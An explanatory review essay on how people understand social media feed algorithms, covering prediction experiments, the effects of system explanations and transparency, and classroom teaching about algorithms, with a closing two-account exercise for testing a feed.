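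The experiment shows that the combination matters a great deal, but it can't rule out that a single condition helps somewhat. The estimate for alignment alone has a standard error of 0.257, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds about two and a half times as high.

### Right answers from wrong ideas

After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and the researchers rated how well each description matched the real rule. People who had found the rule rarely had trouble using it. Those whose descriptions matched completely predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong match predicted 90%.

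Only 133 of the 1,250 people had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them were in the group whose ranking met all three conditions. The paper reports that these 125 were 61% of that group. But the group covered five rankings with about 50 people each, or about 250 people, so 125 is about half. The 61% figure would be right only if the group had about 205 members.

The lower figure gives wrong ideas a larger role. If half the group scored between 90% and 97.5% and the whole group averaged 85%, the other half must have averaged between 73% and 80%. These people predicted the feed fairly well without knowing the rule.

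Participants could predict a feed's order correctly while being wrong about its rule, because many rules put the same posts on top. In the likes feed, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have given the same answer for every pair that the researchers compared. A participant who thought the feed ranked posts by retweets could get a perfect score, and more pairs like these would not have exposed the error. Other correct predictions were coincidences. One woman always put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although her feed used the ratio of likes, retweets and views.

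A prediction test can distinguish two beliefs about an algorithm only if it includes cases where they lead to different predictions, so a good test has to include posts with many retweets and few likes. Otherwise it measures whether people can predict this feed with these posts, and a user who passes may go wrong as soon as the posts change.

Asking people to state the rule is a useful second check, but some may have picked up a pattern they can't put into words. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The right answer depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. Of the 51 people who saw that stretch accurately highlighted, only 14 named the right feature afterwards. Across the study, some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Sanchez,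 Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out in a workshop proposal that researchers also use interviews, drawings and card sorting to study mental models. Each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

Most wrong ideas in the feed experiment led to poor predictions. People whose description had nothing to do with the real rule averaged 55% correct. They tended to fall back on the most familiar factors. Among those whose feed ignored engagement, 44% thought engagement played a part. More than 50 people said they had added factors after getting practice questions wrong. One ended up with views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, without saying how these combined. Such a mixture is hard to disprove because some combination of the factors will fit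 almost any feed, but it's little use for predicting the next pair.

### How far the theory reaches

The researchers themselves decided which rankings were available, compact and aligned. They explain each decision, but some could have gone the other way. For instance, one ranking sorted posts by how much they mention time. The researchers classed it as unavailable, but people still predicted it slightly more than 60% of the time. They suggest independent measures, such as asking users to list the rules they would expect and checking how often users' own rankings agree with the algorithm's. Until someone uses such measures on new algorithms, "unavailable" may partly mean "people didn't guess it".

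In an earlier version of the experiment, which used 12 rankings, people did better than chance on one that divided likes by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact. The term for available and aligned rankings was also significant, contrary to the theory. The researchers found that many participants had used other ideas that happened to fit the posts. In a follow-up, they chose posts without those coincidences, and accuracy fell, which supports their explanation. But they then dropped this ranking and two others from the main experiment, partly because a rule with two ingredients lay in a "gray-area" between compact and not compact. The main experiment, with 25 rankings, is therefore a less severe test than its clean result suggests, because the researchers already knew which kind of ranking caused problems for the theory.

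The set-up also made prediction easier than it is in daily life. Participants knew that there was a rule to find, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer above 15. Each pair set a post from the top eighth of the ranking against one from the bottom eighth, which real users never see. The posts were all political, so differences in tone stood out. The algorithm also never changed. But participants had only about 20 minutes, while real users have months and can discuss what they notice with friends.

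None of the 25 rankings was personalised, although most large feeds are. Popowski and colleagues think "it picks what I like" might be an available and well-aligned idea, but they haven't tested it. Real feeds also mix many aims. X's description of its feed lists fifteen kinds of reaction that count towards a post's score. The theory implies that users will predict such a feed badly, because they have the idea of engagement but don't know the particular mixture the platform uses.

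### Does it help to know how the system works?

The feed experiment tested functional knowledge, since participants only had to predict what the algorithm would do. Other experiments have given people structural knowledge of a system to see whether they then use the system better.

In the classic study, *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct it, for example by asking for more energetic music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it used the words written about artists to decide which ones were similar. Participants then listened for five days.

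Before and after those five days, participants answered six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Those who had learned how the algorithm worked did better both times. The others, who had only used it, did not improve significantly, but their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the better-informed group's.

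Structural knowledge improved people's predictions of what the controls would do, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists. People whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but score improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their answers. The better-informed group had also spent twice as long in training, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra attention.

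In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that suggested the next sentence. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions and how the program filtered them. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

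People who watched the longer video knew more about how the program worked, but they didn't request, accept or edit suggestions at a noticeably different rate. Their letters contained more errors, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also tended to find the program easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the program may have led people to trust it too much.

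That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 42% of those who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but they don't report checking whether it affected the errors in the finished letters. In their eight-person pilot study, the difference went the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. The safer conclusion is that the extra knowledge didn't help. There was little reason to expect it to, since people can spot a spelling mistake without knowing how a language model works.

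Showing people how an algorithm works can even make their predictions of it worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, based on a formula that estimated New York apartment prices. In the first two, participants guessed the price the formula would give. Some saw a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Some could see how much each input counted, while others saw only the resulting prices. All the versions gave the same rounded prices for the apartments used to compare these guesses.

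People who could see the two-ingredient formula guessed its predictions best. Those who could see all eight ingredients and their weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. This fits the idea of compactness, since two weights are easier to hold in mind than eight. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct an obvious mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this rule stayed closer to the inflated price. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment that included a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that seeing the weights had distracted people.

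The best way to explain how an algorithm works also depends on the algorithm. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw weights for each attribute, some saw a tree of if-then rules, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wines, where each attribute pushed the result steadily in one direction, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People found the rules harder to use from memory than when reading them on the screen.

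In another task, participants had to change one attribute so that the AI would give a different answer, and they did worse at this than at predicting the AI's answer. Users face this harder task when they want to change their feed. Someone who can predict that a stranger's video will outrank a friend's post still has to work out how to bring the friend's posts back.

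## Do explanations from the system produce knowledge?

Researchers taught the radio listeners how their service chose songs. Most users never get such a lesson, so anything they learn from the service itself has to come from a line of text under a post or a page behind a button. An explanation here is information a system gives about why it produced an output or how it works in general.

An explanation can have four different effects, and each needs a different question to measure it:

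| Effect | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Does a program choose what you see here? |
| Correct knowledge | Which of these two posts will the feed rank higher? |
| Trust | Is the selection fair and accurate? |
| Sense of control | Can you change what you see? |

An explanation can have one of these effects without the others. Suppose a video is labelled "Chosen for you by our fair and accurate system". A user who thought the feed showed everything learns that videos are selected and may come to trust the selection, but can't predict anything new. Many experiments measure only trust, or ask people how well they think they understand the system. Such self-ratings have the same weakness as those in AMCA.

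### Explaining the Facebook feed

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, compared different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed works. They also helped participants decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct and its behaviour sensible and consistent.

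"Correct" here describes the feed's output, not the participants' beliefs. The experiment measured awareness, a sense of control and several other judgements, but a person can form a firmer opinion about bias or control without being right.

*Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) points out that the explanations described the feed in general. This may be why they did more to make people aware of the algorithm than to help them judge its output. Someone who reads that Facebook ranks posts learns that some posts may never appear. But to judge whether Facebook was right to leave out a particular post from a friend, that person would need to know about the post.

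### A lower grade than expected

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested how much explanation to give people who are disappointed by a system's result. In an online course, learners graded one another's essays, and a program combined the grades after adjusting for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three explanations. The first group read only a one-sentence statement that this was the grade they had received from their peers. The second read about the adjustment and the statistical procedure behind it. The third read the same explanation as the second and also saw each peer's original grade and how the program had adjusted it.

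Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into an index of trust from 0 to 6, and classed learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

| What learners saw | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
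|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The procedure as well | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The procedure and the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading less than the others did, except when they read only about the procedure. Kizilcec concludes that a moderate explanation restores trust and that too much information destroys it again. The gap closed, but only about three-fifths of the change came from higher trust among disappointed learners, and the rest came from lower trust among the others. The six groups averaged 17 people each, so either change could be partly due to chance.

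Unlike the moderate explanation, the fullest one included the grades themselves, which may have drawn learners' attention back to the result they disliked. Kizilcec also considers a simpler possibility, that the extra figures confused people. Learners rated their own understanding lower with the fullest explanation than with the moderate one, as they would if the figures had confused them.

Nobody tested what the learners knew, and the trust figures are a poor guide to it. Trust was highest among satisfied learners who had read only the single sentence, which left out the adjustment. According to Kizilcec, most learners thought that peer grades were simple averages, and the sentence would have confirmed their mistake. The moderate explanation corrected it, but may have reassured learners more than it informed them. Few people could have learned much from the words "expectation maximization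 algorithm", and the explanation presented the adjustment as a way to remove bias, which Kizilcec thinks may have been necessary for people to react well.

### A meter that rates emotions

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied how people reacted to a program whose workings the researchers could show almost completely. People wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience while the program's meter rated how positive or negative the text was. The program used a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and updated its rating whenever the person typed one of them. Its ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

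The researchers randomly assigned 41 people to one of two versions. One showed only the meter, and the other also coloured each word according to its weight. Afterwards, people rated the meter's accuracy. They also rated how positive their writing was and how positive the meter had judged it to be, and the difference between these two answers measured how far the meter had departed from their expectations. With rounded figures, the researchers' regression is:

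A = 6.99 − 1.74M − 1.41W + 1.06MW

A is the accuracy rating, M is the mismatch in points, and W is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for the others. With no mismatch, the colours lower the predicted rating from 7.0 to 5.6. If the mismatch is three points, they raise it from 1.8 to 3.5. The predicted ratings with and without the colours are equal at a mismatch of about 1.3 points.

The colours therefore reassured people the meter had surprised, but unsettled those who had found it accurate. The evidence for the reassurance is thin, because most people thought the meter was accurate, so few can have had a large mismatch. The researchers also measured the mismatch after people had used the meter, when the colours could already have influenced their answers.

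Some of the loss of confidence that Springer and Whittaker treat as a drawback of transparency came from better knowledge. One person wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw that the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive. That person learned that the program ignores context, which was a good reason to trust it less. Two people who saw only the meter thought it was reacting to their typing speed.

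The best evidence about knowledge comes from interviews with 12 students, ten of which the researchers could analyse. Just half of the students who first saw only the meter worked out roughly what it did. One of the others couldn't tell what it was measuring until the coloured words appeared, but then correctly explained that the program rated words one at a time, so a sentence about a best friend's arrest gained points for "best friend".

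Another student had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words. The colours didn't fit this theory, and the student was left with no theory at all. The theory was wrong because one strongly negative word, such as "angry", can outweigh several mildly positive ones. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), which apparently draws on the same interviews, describes a student who resolved a similar conflict. This student's text had more green words than red ones, yet the meter rated it negative. After some thought, the student realised that "upset" carried more weight than the other words. An explanation that contradicts a person's theory can thus lead to a better one, but only if the person keeps thinking.

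Accurate information can look like a mistake. Several students expected the word "I" to be neutral and were puzzled that the program gave it a slightly negative weight. The weight was reasonable, because earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to low mood, but the colours showed the students what the program did without explaining why.

In a separate study, 74 people used both versions. Before trying them, they expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate, with an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24. Afterwards, half preferred each version, and they trusted the two about equally. About a quarter of those who chose the plain meter said they preferred it because it considered the whole text. Both versions used the same program, which didn't do this, but the plain meter hid the errors on individual words, so these people could believe that it did.

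### Why timing matters

Springer and Whittaker draw on psychological research suggesting that people rely on quick impressions until something contradicts them, and only then examine the details. A surprising result therefore makes people more likely to read an explanation and use it to revise their beliefs.

Explanations can also be a nuisance. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect to hear as much as they need and no more. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had experimenters break such expectations, for example by answering "How are you?" with a question about whether the speaker meant their health, money or school work. People reacted with exasperation. Springer and Whittaker expect users to feel the same about systems that explain too much. They cite a study in which users of Google's search suggestions thought explanations weren't worth the effort of reading.

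Facebook users ask for explanations at much the same times. For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 people, nearly all aged 18 to 30, who used the site for at least two hours a day. They mostly wanted explanations for unfamiliar content, and they wanted them short, free of technical terms and available on request. Haque and colleagues suggest letting users mark a recommendation as familiar or unfamiliar and then offering an explanation. But the participants only imagined the explanations, and people who tried both versions of the emotion meter didn't prefer the one they had expected to be more accurate. The interviews show what users think they want, which may not be what would teach them something.

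Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, in which a system starts with a simple explanation and adds detail each time the user asks for more. For example, the emotion meter could have a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would show a sentence about positive and negative words, and the second would highlight the few words that mattered most. Further presses would reveal the remaining words and where the data came from. One student had suggested the idea by pressing the button that revealed the coloured words, then trying to press it again. Springer and Whittaker did not test this design, so its benefits are a reasonable inference from the interviews.

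Explanations on request also don't cover what users fail to notice. A user may press a button to find out about a strange advert, but won't think to ask about a friend's missing posts, because nothing looks strange without them.

An explanation can also come too early. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of controls for social media feeds, one interface displayed a notice after every press that showed what it had recorded. Participants were evenly split between seeing the notice as a view into the system and seeing it as something to dismiss. Six participants discovered a problem by reading the feed itself, which in each case had moved in the right direction but too far. Five ran deliberate tests, such as reversing a preference and refreshing the page.

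The notices couldn't have warned the six participants, because the size of a change can only be seen in the feed. But *PILOT* notes that the feed shows an outcome without its cause. People had to connect what they had pressed with what later appeared, the same step that the people with unwanted TikTok videos found hard.

### One result or the whole process

Some explanations cover a single result, such as why a video appeared, while others cover the whole process, such as how a service ranks all its videos. An explanation of one result is easier to relate to what is on the screen, but users can easily overgeneralize from it.

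*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most methods for explaining complex programs are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading", because they describe a simplified model of the program. Suppose a shop ranks a product higher for each good review up to 100 and ignores the rest. The explanation "one more good review would move this up" is correct for a product with 40 good reviews, but a seller who applies it to a product with 400 will be wrong.

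The paper also argues, from research in philosophy and psychology, that people who ask "why" want an answer that draws a contrast, selects among the causes and lets them ask further questions. In the toy feed from the start, a user might ask why the stranger's video appeared instead of the friend's post. "People are likely to like it" is true but doesn't answer this, because people are even more likely to like the friend's post. The comments made the difference, so a good answer would mention them and leave out the likes.

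*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) compared local and global explanations in a service that recommends research papers to computer scientists. In a follow-up study with a time limit, participants looked for papers that the service had wrongly recommended or wrongly left out. Neither kind of explanation made them clearly better at this. The task tested something close to knowledge, since participants had to find the service's mistakes, but the conditions may have hidden any benefit from the explanations. Researchers are used to judging papers by their titles, the topics were not their own, and the mistakes may have been easy to find without help.

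How specific the wording is also matters. "Based on your activity" fits almost any item in a feed, so it can hardly be wrong, but nobody can predict anything from it. "Because you watched three cooking videos to the end yesterday" lets the user guess what will happen if they stop watching such videos. The users Haque and colleagues interviewed wanted wording like this. One proposed that Facebook explain a suggested group by naming a similar group the user already belongs to and the number of members the two groups share.

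Specific wording makes a true explanation more useful and a false one more harmful. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes an audit of the "why am I seeing this?" button that Facebook added to adverts in 2017. The researchers ran their own advertising campaigns, so they knew whom each advert targeted. They found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Suppose an advertiser targets runners in their thirties, but the explanation mentions only their age. A runner who reads it will believe something true about the advert, but will probably also wrongly conclude that everyone that age gets it.

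In a 2018 study, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 32 people why they had received an advert, what advertising algorithms had inferred about them and how advertisers used this information. People preferred explanations that they could understand and that had a recognisable link to who they were, as long as the explanations weren't creepy. Many of the inferences were wrong, and people who had thought the algorithms were perfect stopped believing it. The study measured people's perceptions, not their knowledge, but the explanations apparently corrected a false belief by exposing the algorithms' errors. Seeing such errors could also help people who think their phones listen to them, because a system that overheard every conversation should make fewer mistakes.

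Even a specific, accurate explanation may not teach people the rule. In the wavy-line experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues, most people who saw the decisive stretch of the line highlighted still didn't name the feature that mattered. The highlighting showed only where the feature was.

### Reassurance without information

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the system. An example is "We recommend this video because our algorithm selected it for you." In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues reported that placebo explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones. A rise in trust after an explanation therefore doesn't show that anyone has learned anything from it.

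Other research suggests that people are easily reassured. Springer and Whittaker cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when it had controls that did nothing, and in which people found random output moderately accurate. In another study, an animation that only appeared to show a system at work made people overconfident in the system, even when it made mistakes. Controls that do nothing still make people feel in control, so researchers can't treat that feeling as evidence of knowledge either.

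In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner designed explanations to address reasons why people avoid news, such as distrust, but the explanations didn't persuade the people they were meant for. Explanations written to get people interested in articles may also contain little information about how the recommender works.

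An experiment with Wikidata, the free database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia and other services, gives reason for caution about people's feeling that they understand an algorithm. *Examining the Impact of Algorithm Awareness on Wikidata's Recommender System Recoin* (Benjamin, Müller-Birn and Razniewski, 2020) studied Recoin, a tool that suggests missing facts for an entry based on what similar entries contain. The researchers asked 105 people, in five groups of 21, to add facts to the entry for the astronaut Chris Hadfield. One group worked without Recoin. Two used the original version, one of them after an introduction to the tool. Another used a version with a written explanation of how Recoin calculates its suggestions.

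The last group used an interactive version. Instead of a relevance score of 67.03% for "time in space", they saw that 549 of 819 astronauts had this fact in their entries. They could also move a slider to filter the suggestions and choose which facts counted in the comparison. Everyone had ten minutes to work on the entry, then received a grade from A to F based on how much more complete it had become by Recoin's measure.

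Participants rated how well they understood their grade. The median was 3 out of 5 in all four groups that used Recoin, and 2 in the group that didn't. The ratings in the written and interactive groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.98), though with 21 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also rated fairness, accuracy and trust. The median fairness rating was 6 out of 7 in the interactive group and 4 in the written group, even though the two groups had the same median rating for understanding.

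The only evidence of what participants knew comes from their comments. Benjamin and colleagues found just one fundamentally accurate account of Recoin, from someone who suspected that the grade depended on how relevant the added facts were to astronauts. This person had rated trust at 6 out of 7 but received a D, and was in a group that saw neither the written explanation nor the interactive version. The researchers sampled the comments and didn't set a test, so others may have understood Recoin without writing about it. Still, the comments give no sign that either new version improved participants' knowledge.

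The result also casts doubt on Kizilcec's index, which Benjamin and colleagues reused. The index averages people's answers about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust. In Kizilcec's study, these answers were closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. In the Recoin study, alpha was only 0.65 for the written explanation and 0.51 for the interactive version. The average could therefore rise because people found a system fairer, even if their understanding stayed the same.

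### Does seeing a system mean understanding it?

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the best-known case against relying on transparency. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a classification of transparency cues on social media, draws on it. Ananny and Crawford describe a two-step ideal in which seeing a system lets people know how it works, and knowing how it works lets them govern it. They list ten limitations of this ideal, which together weaken both steps.

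People who can see inside a system may still not understand it, because a company can bury what matters in detail, the system may change after they look, and even its builders may not fully understand it. People who do understand it may still be unable to govern it, because they often have no power to act on what they learn. Ananny and Crawford also argue that an algorithmic system includes people and institutions as well as code. Looking inside the program won't show how these parts work together, just as X's published weights don't show what other users will post.

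Several experiments support their doubt about the first step. Seeing all eight weights in the apartment price formula made people worse at predicting its results, and some readers of X's code misinterpreted weights they could see. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, a primer for policymakers and others, likewise says that many members of the public lack the technical knowledge to interpret an algorithm even after a company has made it public.

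The emotion meter is the best counterexample. The coloured words didn't show how the researchers calculated the weights or what data they used, yet several students learned from them how the program judged a text. This partial disclosure worked under unusually good conditions. The students knew how they had felt, so they could recognise a wrong rating. The program had only one simple rule, and people could test it by changing a word and watching the meter. In the study with 41 people, 17 said they had changed their writing to influence the rating.

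A feed offers few of these advantages. Its users don't know which posts it should have shown them, many factors affect the order, and the result of an experiment may take days to appear. This supports only a fairly modest reply to Ananny and Crawford, that a partial explanation can teach people something true if it comes when they have a question and they can check it. Their doubt about the second step remains, because a user who learns that a feed gives comments ten times the weight of likes still can't change that weight.

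Some knowledge, however, is useful even to people who have no control over the system. For example, a feed could end with the line "12 of your friends posted today, and you have seen posts from 5." The user would then have a reason to look up the other seven before deciding that they had stopped posting, even though the line would not explain how the feed ranks posts.

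## Can people be taught how algorithms work?

Explanations inside an app have to be short, and the company that runs the algorithm writes them. Teachers have more time and can test what people have learned. But Gagrčin and colleagues found little research on the effects of teaching people about algorithms, compared with research on lessons about media in general. Many people learn about algorithms outside class. In 2020, Project Information Literacy, a US research group, reported that students who used tricks to "confuse algorithms" had learned those tricks more often from peers than in class.

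### A video and a simulated feed

Brodsky, Zomberg and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Fostering Algorithm Awareness*, showed 244 college students a video about either internet algorithms or internet storage. Those who saw the algorithm video better understood how search engines personalise results. Both groups watched a video about the internet, so extra attention from the researchers can't easily explain the difference, though it could in the radio experiment. The result shows that a video can teach a particular fact, but not how long students remember it.

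The students knew a lot about media, but this knowledge was only sometimes related to their awareness of algorithms. An ordinary media literacy course may therefore leave out algorithms without anyone noticing.

In *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children’s Understanding*, Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues (2025) tested a longer programme with 209 Finnish pupils aged 11 to 15. A researcher who had worked with the same classes the year before led two workshops, about four hours in total. In the first, pairs of pupils built a profile of a mystery person from traces such as searches, music and locations. In the second, they used Somekone, a classroom app that looks like Instagram. One pupil scrolled through pictures while a second device showed what the app was recording, how many points each action earned and which five pictures would come next.

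Somekone, a social media app for teaching, lets pupils see an action and its effect side by side, which users of a real feed can't do. *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* (2024) describes the app, which is meant to teach pupils how a service collects data, builds profiles, measures engagement and recommends content.

Before the first workshop and about a week after the second, pupils answered written questions about Jarmo, an invented Instagram user.

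| What the answer contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed account of the data Instagram collects about Jarmo | 10% | 31% |
| No such data, or no answer | 15% | 16% |
| The influence of users who resemble Jarmo on what he sees | 3% | 16% |
| Nothing correct about the influence of other users | 57% | 36% |
| An advanced account of how Instagram keeps Jarmo on the app | 1% | 9% |

The most interesting gain concerns how other users' actions affect a pupil's recommendations, because nobody can see that influence by looking at their own feed. The gain was limited, though. After the lessons, 73% of pupils said they were aware of this influence and 64% could write something relevant about it, but only 16% mentioned similar users. The share who couldn't name any data that Instagram collects didn't fall, so on that question the lessons mainly helped pupils who could already name some.

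There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### Eleven sessions on YouTube

For the doctoral thesis *Grounded critical digital literacies*, Adams-Grigorieff (2023) ran an online after-school club for 11 Californian sixth-graders in early 2021. The club met 11 times over two and a half months. The students spent the first half investigating YouTube, which they all used, and the second half making videos about algorithms and data.

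The investigations mostly consisted of comparing screens. One group found that many of the videos on their home pages came from channels they didn't subscribe to. Another looked at YouTube's trending page and noticed that one boy lacked a "fashion and beauty" filter that Adams-Grigorieff had. Adams-Grigorieff suggested that YouTube might be choosing filters by gender. The boy then updated his software and the filter appeared, which undermined the theory and taught the group how easily a plausible explanation can fail. Alone, he would probably never have known the filter was missing.

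In the final survey, five of the nine pupils who defined an algorithm gave a clear technical description, mentioning data collection or advertising. The other four were less sure, and one repeated a phrase from her group's video word for word. Some pupils had also picked up a new misunderstanding. After watching a film about data tracking that had ominous music, they began to discuss whether algorithms were good or bad. One pupil had become wary of algorithms without learning what they do, and warned that an algorithm "could strike out of nowhere".

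Gagrčin and colleagues cite the club as evidence that pupils' understanding and agency grew throughout the course. This evidence is fairly weak because the pupils were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and their teacher interviewed them soon after the club ended. Most said they had become more aware but had changed little or nothing about how they used social media. One girl did start experimenting at home. She and a cousin skipped the questionnaires that YouTube shows after adverts, and she thought this had changed all their recommendations. They had no second feed for comparison, so she couldn't tell whether it had.

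### What people find in their own data

Many services let users download the data held about them. In *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026) helped 27 people aged 12 to 16 export their viewing histories from YouTube, TikTok or Netflix. The histories contained between 100 and 60,000 videos. Their software turned each history into a map, with similar videos close together and a different colour for each service. A timeline let participants see how their viewing had changed. Participants explored their maps for about 40 minutes, and the researchers interviewed them in the same session.

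Most participants already knew that what they watched affected what a service recommended, but they had hardly thought about how long it kept the record. One 14-year-old saw no point in TikTok saving last year's data, because her interests had changed since then. Some histories went back to 2015, when their owners were four or five. Participants also discovered that their YouTube histories included adverts. One was puzzled by a cluster labelled "writing assistance" until he realised it came from adverts for Grammarly, a writing tool.

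People are unlikely to learn these facts by scrolling. But an export mostly shows what goes into an algorithm, not what the algorithm does with it. The researchers' software created the clusters on the map, and the platforms may group the same videos differently. A 12-year-old who found a piano cluster supposed that "they" thought she would like the piano, although the map couldn't show what any platform had inferred about her.

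The combined map could also mislead people into thinking that platforms share their data. Kondo and colleagues say it helped participants recognise that companies can profile them across platforms, and some participants worried about platforms sharing their data. But the researchers had combined the three histories themselves, so the map would look the same even if Netflix and TikTok had never exchanged any data. It is useful for showing what someone with all three files could infer, but it isn't evidence that anyone else has them all.

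### Auditing a platform together

In an algorithm audit, people give a system chosen inputs and record its outputs. *Algorithm-Literacy as a Subset of Media and Information Literacy* (2024) describes Crossover, a European project in which journalists, fact-checkers, developers and media educators audited several platforms. They placed small computers in nine Belgian homes to imitate what users do online. On all nine, when "Donbass" was typed into Google, it suggested "Donbass Insider", the name of a site that spread false Russian claims about the war in Ukraine.

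A person who sees this suggestion at home can't tell whether it reflects their own past searches. Nine identical results make that unlikely, but they came from automated requests, and people with years of search history might have seen something else. The project turned this and three other investigations into podcasts and quizzes for teachers, but didn't test whether learners understood more after using them.

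The same is true of much work on teaching about algorithms, which concentrates on designing lessons. Shultz Colby's *Theorycrafting Algorithms* examines the work of university writing students who systematically tested an algorithm. In *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design*, Noh, Fields and colleagues (2025) had teenagers advise computer science teachers who were planning lessons on auditing. Ridley's *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* collects seven folk theories from Spotify users as a starting point for library courses. In a 2023 dissertation, Moss adapted older students' lessons for third and fourth graders and recommended further research on how teachers assess what pupils have learned.

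Demonstrations can also mislead students. Marquette University's *Algorithmic literacy & web searching* (2025), a lesson plan on how browsing affects search results, warns that some effects may not appear for instructors who have turned off personalised adverts or use a blocker. Students who see no difference might conclude that browsing has no effect.

People also remember a startling recommendation and forget the ordinary ones around it, and keeping a record helps with this. According to Gagrčin and colleagues, studies of teaching suggest that people learn from media diaries and from systematically changing an input and watching the output. A diary might list what a person did in an app each day and what the app then showed them. It is a better check on a theory than memory, but it covers only one feed.

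### An exercise with two accounts

By using a second account, a user can see roughly what would have happened if they had behaved differently. The following version suits a short-video app that allows second accounts.

1. Write down a prediction, such as "An account that watches cooking videos to the end will get more of them."
2. Open two new accounts on the same day, with the same age, language and location, on similar phones. Follow nobody. Toss a coin to decide which will be account A.
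3. Scroll through 100 videos on each account at the same time of day. On account A, watch every cooking video to the end. Swipe past all other videos after five seconds, and do the same with every video on account B.
4. The next day, open both accounts at the same time and list the first 50 videos on each. Again swipe after five seconds, so that making the list doesn't introduce another difference.
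5. Ask someone who doesn't know which list is which to mark the cooking videos, then count them.

Suppose account A's list has 14 cooking videos and account B's has five. If these 19 videos had been split between the two lists at random, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because videos in a feed don't arrive independently. Once an app tries a topic on an account, it may show several similar videos, so the feeds of two new accounts can come to differ by chance.

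A class can deal with this by repeating the exercise. If six groups each use their own pair of accounts and account A gets more cooking videos in all six pairs, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 64. The class would then have good evidence that watching cooking videos to the end currently brings more of them to new accounts on this app. It still wouldn't know how much weight the app gives to viewing time, whether an account with five years of history would respond as quickly, or why the company designed the app this way.

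Finding no difference proves even less. Suppose watching to the end raises the share of cooking videos only from 10% to 14%, or two extra videos in 50 on average. About one time in three, account A would still show no more cooking videos than account B. The effect might also take longer than a day to appear.

Two accounts are enough to show learners how to test a belief about a feed, but researchers need far more to measure how often a platform does something across its users. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing recommendations, cites a study that trained thousands of automated accounts to measure whether YouTube recommended extreme content.

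### How long the knowledge lasts and where it applies

The Finnish pupils took their second test about a week after the lessons, and the interviews about exported data took place on the same day. Neither can show what people remember months later, which is what a lesson's value depends on.

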